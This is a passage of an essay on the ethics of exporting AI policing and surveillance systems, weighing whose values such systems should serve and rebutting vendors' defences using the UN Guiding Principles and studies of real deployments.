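The philosopher Travis LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that any claim that an AI system is aligned must specify with whom. LaCroix distinguishes "shareholders", who build, sell, use or regulate the system, from "stakeholders", whom it affects. Vendors and police are shareholders, while a passer-by on camera is only a stakeholder. The most serious conflicts arise where the two groups do not overlap. In predictive policing, LaCroix notes, the communities most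 affected have the least opportunity to correct the software. The distinction explains how one system can suit the police and fail the neighbourhood, but not whose aims should prevail.

### The developer's values

A developer must make some choices before it has a buyer, and it may see dangers that the buyer prefers to ignore. A buyer's instructions can also be harmful themselves, which is a reason to limit how far an AI system follows them, as Iason Gabriel points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020).

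Gabriel also raises the main objection. Reasonable people disagree about how to live, and evidence and argument will not bring them all to one view, so a company that designs AI around a single moral doctrine imposes it on people who reject it. When the technology is powerful, this can become a form of domination. He cites a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, in which companies had written the largest share and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Those regions include Argentina, Uganda and Kazakhstan, which all import policing technology.

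Developers' values may also be worse than their customers'. Hikvision made a value judgement when it offered a filter that picks out ethnic minorities. The objection is weaker when a company refuses to build such a filter, because the buyer's country can still do without one or build its own. Shipping the filter to everybody makes that choice for all of them.

### The importing government's values

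The case for following the importing government's values rests on self-determination. A country's own officials know its laws and its crime problems, and in a democracy voters can remove them. Gabriel draws on the political philosopher John Rawls, who thought that even non-liberal societies could live under principles of justice that their members endorse. On this view, a developer should align a system with the public principles of the society that uses it. Mauritius can decide whether cameras should catch speeding drivers, and a Chinese or American developer has no obvious standing to overrule it.

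Gabriel accepts this only if the principles have "the right kind of support" within the society. He rejects the idea that "whoever happens to govern a territory" acquires the right to decide how AI is used there. Myanmar's junta, for example, governs people who did not choose it. The law of self-determination supports his view, since the first article of both main UN human rights covenants gives the right to "all peoples" and does not mention governments. A government can invoke this right only to the extent that it represents the people.

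### The population's values

Serving the people directly may seem simpler. They pay for the system and live under it, and police will stop some of them because of it. In a later essay, also based on Rawls, Gabriel argues that AI that shapes the basic structure of society must meet a standard of public justification and support citizens' rights, and that its effect on the worst-off needs particular attention.

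People within a population hold different values. Suppose three groups of equal size must choose among no live face recognition, searches for fugitives only, and a system that identifies everyone. One group does not trust the police to draw up the list of fugitives, so it would rather everyone be treated alike.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values privacy | None | Fugitives only | Everyone |
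| Fears crime | Fugitives only | Everyone | None |
| Distrusts police lists | Everyone | None | Fugitives only |

Of the three groups, two prefer no system to a search for fugitives, two prefer a search for fugitives to identifying everyone, and two prefer identifying everyone to no system. Every option therefore loses to another, and whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved more generally that, with three or more options, any method of combining individual rankings into a consistent group ranking must break at least one mild condition of reasonableness.

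A clear majority can be more dangerous than a voting cycle, because 90 per cent of a country may be happy for the police to track the other 10 per cent. Gabriel argues that developers may need to build in limits on oppressive practices even when those practices have widespread support. He also warns that people who have had few opportunities may come to expect little and ask for little. For example, someone the police have stopped every week since childhood might tell a pollster that they don't object to surveillance cameras.

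### An international minimum

Human rights law would protect that minority without requiring everyone to share a philosophy. Supporters find grounds for it in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought, and Gabriel calls this an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same rule for different reasons. Many importing governments have signed human rights treaties, so a vendor that relies on those treaties is holding its customer to promises the customer has already made.

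The most widely supported human rights give designers the least guidance. Nearly everyone accepts a right not to be tortured, but police cannot use that right to decide how similar two faces must be before an officer stops someone. Rights that would give designers more guidance, such as claims to particular services, have much less support. Gabriel adds that human rights doctrine mainly governs the relationship between states and individuals, so somebody still has to work out what it requires of software.

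Rawls's "veil of ignorance" can help with some of the remaining choices. Under it, people choose rules as if they did not know their own beliefs or position in society. Someone choosing settings for the British police database this way might turn out to be a robbery victim, a fugitive or a Black woman with an old custody photograph. They would probably accept losing a few correct matches to avoid a setting that puts most of the errors on one group. A practical weakness of the method is that the person imagining these positions may know very little about being stopped by the police in Kampala.

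The most defensible arrangement seems to be to hold every buyer to the same minimum human rights standards and let other rules be decided locally. Germany and Mauritius could then set different rules for finding car thieves, but neither could use the system to hunt peaceful protesters. Vendors would still have to judge whether a local decision reflects what the people want or only what their government wants.

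### When a government acts against its people

LaCroix applies the principal-agent framework from economics to people and AI systems. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who may want something different or know things the principal cannot see. Economists also use the framework for citizens and their representatives. In policing, citizens delegate to a government, the government to a police force, and the police to software. Software that follows police instructions perfectly can therefore still work against citizens if the government or the police force has failed to act for them.

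Citizens often cannot tell whether it has, because they do not see the searches. A vendor cannot be certain either, but before signing a contract it can ask whether a published law permits the intended use, whether anyone independent has reviewed it, and whether objections have ever changed a decision. Knowing that a country holds elections is a poor substitute for knowing these things. Serbia, an electoral autocracy, withdrew two draft surveillance laws after objections, while Israel, a democracy, recorded the calls of Palestinians who had no vote.

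The people under surveillance almost never sign the contract, and in Mauritius even the state's auditors saw only extracts of it. A vendor could still consult groups whose members are likely to face false matches, or local lawyers if open consultation would put people in danger, though it can't ask fugitives to comment on a watchlist. If the importing government forbids all such consultation, that refusal is useful information for the vendor.

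### Causing, contributing and being linked

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011, are the main international standard for what companies owe in these situations. They create no new legal obligations, so they don't address the question the judges decided in the Cisco case, which was who could sue. They distinguish three ways a company can be involved in harm. The examples in the table apply the principles to policing technology, and the companies concerned might dispute them.

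| Relation to the harm | Possible example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Geedge sharing foreign internet users' data with students in China | Stop, and help to put the harm right |
| It contributes to the harm | A vendor building keyword filters for a junta | Stop contributing, use leverage to reduce the remaining harm, and help to put it right |
| The harm is directly linked to its product through a business relationship | Ordinary network equipment that a dealer sells on to an intelligence agency | Use leverage, try to gain more, and consider ending the relationship if that fails |

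John Ruggie (2016), who drafted the principles, gave a manufacturing example of contribution, in which a company's purchasing decisions encourage its suppliers to cut corners on labour standards. The company does not mistreat the workers itself, but its conduct makes mistreatment more likely. A vendor that rewards its sales staff for every extra database a police force connects could be in a similar position.

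A company's position under the principles can change over time, and its "activities" include omissions as well as actions. A vendor may be only linked to the first wrongful arrest, but if it learns of the arrest and keeps sending the same updates, it becomes harder to argue that it has not contributed to later ones.

Leverage is a company's ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever causes the harm. A company without enough leverage should try to gain more, for example by offering training or acting together with other companies. Before leaving, it should consider how severe the abuse is and whether leaving would itself harm people's rights. If it stays, it should be able to show what it is doing about the abuse and accept the reputational, financial and legal consequences.

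Vendors usually have the most leverage before the contract is signed. The International Bar Association's *Corporate responsibility in age of surveillance and transnational repression* recommends three contract terms: a ban on surveillance of journalists, political opponents and activists, an independent human rights assessment before deployment, and a right to terminate for misuse. Google and Amazon, by contrast, reportedly gave up the right to suspend service in the Nimbus contract.

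Governments have duties too. The United Nations expects states to take extra steps with companies they own or support through export credit agencies, which would cover a state bank that lends money for cameras. However, human rights law does not generally require a state to regulate what its companies do abroad. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) confirms that governments that buy AI must protect people from abuse, and that victims should have an effective remedy. The UN human rights chief reported that states' obligations concerning AI have had comparatively little attention and urgently need clarifying, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*.

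### Who answers after an incident

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) provides some evidence on how often anyone responds to harm in practice. It covers 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. Among the cases where the developer and the deployer (the organisation using the system) were known and different, 37 per cent involved a government deployer and harm to the public, which is roughly 95 cases, based on the study's other percentages. About a third of these concerned police, and seven of the police cases involved ShotSpotter, a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings.

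Richards and colleagues found only one formal response among all the government cases, in Detroit, where police changed their rules on face recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit but continued to defend the technology. Across the database, knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. Cases in which one organisation both built and ran the system made up 45 per cent of all incidents but only 33 per cent of those with a response.

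The 37 per cent figure is not a measure of governments' share of AI harm, because the database depends on what journalists report, nearly always in English, and on what a small number of contributors submit. The ShotSpotter cases may reflect the interests of a few editors, and a secret search in Myanmar would probably never appear. The study also does not separate exported systems from domestic ones, and a missing response in the database does not prove that nobody apologised or paid compensation. The study is better evidence that developers and governments rarely explain themselves in public than of how often each does harm.

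### The defence that the tool is neutral

Vendors often argue that a tool is neutral and only its user can do wrong. This is partly true, since Utimaco's interception software works in much the same way whether or not a judge has approved the search, and a camera can record kidnappers and protesters alike.

Predictive policing shows where the argument fails. The software is meant to reduce crime, but developers cannot measure future crime, so they often train it on past arrests. LaCroix notes that arrests are a better measure of where the police have been than of crime. Suppose two districts have equal crime, but 60 of a city's 100 patrols work in the first. If each patrol makes one arrest, the first district records 60 arrests and the second 40. Software that assigns patrols in proportion to arrests will keep sending 60 to the first district, and its data will never show that crime is equal.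 If it sends extra patrols to whichever district has more arrests, the gap will grow. The fault lies in the developer's choice of data, since no officer has misused the software.

Under OHCHR B-Tech's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020), a paper from a UN human rights office project, a technology company's duty to examine its own practices includes design and engineering. A comparison of real systems gives some idea of what to look for. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, followed six systems through ten stages, from the original idea and the purchase to testing, oversight and current use:

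- Flock Safety's number plate cameras in the United States
- police face recognition vans in Britain
- SlimmeCheck, which looked for welfare fraud in Amsterdam
- Lavender, which the Israeli army used to recommend people in Gaza as targets
- the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang
- Sfera, a face recognition system in the Moscow metro

Sania and colleagues expected the features that enable authoritarian practices to differ between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear division. For example, systems in both combined large databases and had gaps in oversight. Human checks failed in two of the democracies' systems. Officers using Lavender reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. American police often gave such vague reasons for searching Flock's data that an auditor could learn little from them.

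They conclude that developers should assume a government system may be repurposed, and should build in technical safeguards that do not depend on users behaving well. Their clearest example is Sfera, which they say Moscow introduced as a way for passengers to pay, but which police had used by 2022 to detain 141 people over protests. Such a safeguard need not let a foreign company choose whom the police look for. In Buenos Aires, a log that administrators could not delete would have preserved the 356 records that somebody erased, without changing who was on the watchlist.

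The study is weaker evidence about exports than its subject suggests, because five of the six systems were developed domestically and only the British vans used foreign software. Sania and colleagues chose cases with enough public information in English and looked for features that enable abuse, leaving features that prevent it for later work. Six such cases can show that repurposing happens, but not how often. Most of the systems also had little public information about their design, so the comparison can establish only so much about developers' choices.

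### The defences of sovereignty and ignorance

A vendor may defend itself by saying that it obeyed local law and that its customer is a sovereign state. Under the Guiding Principles, a company's responsibility to respect human rights goes beyond compliance with national law and exists whether or not the state meets its own obligations. A government's sovereign right to run its police force does not entitle it to any particular company's help. In a briefing for investors in spyware, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2025) describes both assurances about local law and promises to sell only to democracies as "reputational cover, not risk controls". The argument for deferring to the state is stronger when its decision is lawful, publicly debated and harms no one's basic rights, such as a choice between two reasonable periods for keeping footage.

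Not knowing how a product is used can be a real excuse for its developer. BSR's *Best Practices for Human Rights Due Diligence in Tech Sales Channels*, a brief funded by Hewlett Packard Enterprise, acknowledges that companies selling through partners often do not know who ends up using their products or how. The United Nations makes some allowance for this by letting a company with too many business relationships to check them all start with the riskiest. But the company should repeat its checks throughout the relationship, including when social tensions rise. A large protest movement in a customer's country would be an obvious time to do so.

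A vendor may have had no way to learn that an officer searched for a particular journalist, but that does not excuse it from noticing that the country jails journalists. It could also require the police to report summary figures regularly, such as the size of the watchlist, the match threshold and the number of searches, without seeing any names. In Buenos Aires, the number of requests to the identity registry would have been enough to cause alarm, because it was far larger than the number of people on the warrant list.

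### The defence that somebody else would have sold it

Vendors argue that a competitor would supply the system if they did not, both to defend their own sales and to oppose export controls. This is the hardest of the four defences to rebut, because it may be true. But it succeeds completely only if a competitor is certain to step in, does so immediately and is equally capable. Suppose a system would lead to 100 wrongful arrests in a year. If the vendor refuses to sell it, and there is an 80 per cent chance that a competitor supplies an equivalent after six months, the expected number in the first year falls to 40. These numbers are invented, and a real replacement could arrive sooner or be more harmful. But a vendor that relies on this defence should be able to say who the competitor is and how soon it could deliver.

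The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops them. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Judged only by results, George should accept, but Williams thought this left out the special responsibility people have for what they themselves do. Companies don't have consciences, though their engineers do, and the point about responsibility does not depend on conscience alone. If the availability of other sellers excused a sale, five vendors offering the same system could each point to the other four, and nobody would be responsible for a sale that one of them had made.

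The three relations in the Guiding Principles also depend on what the company did, regardless of who might have taken its place. Competitors matter when a company decides whether to leave, because it should consider whether its departure would make things worse. A vendor may have a good reason to stay if it has persuaded a police force to keep proper logs and accept outside audits and its likely replacement would remove both, but it cannot use that argument if it has secured no such limits.
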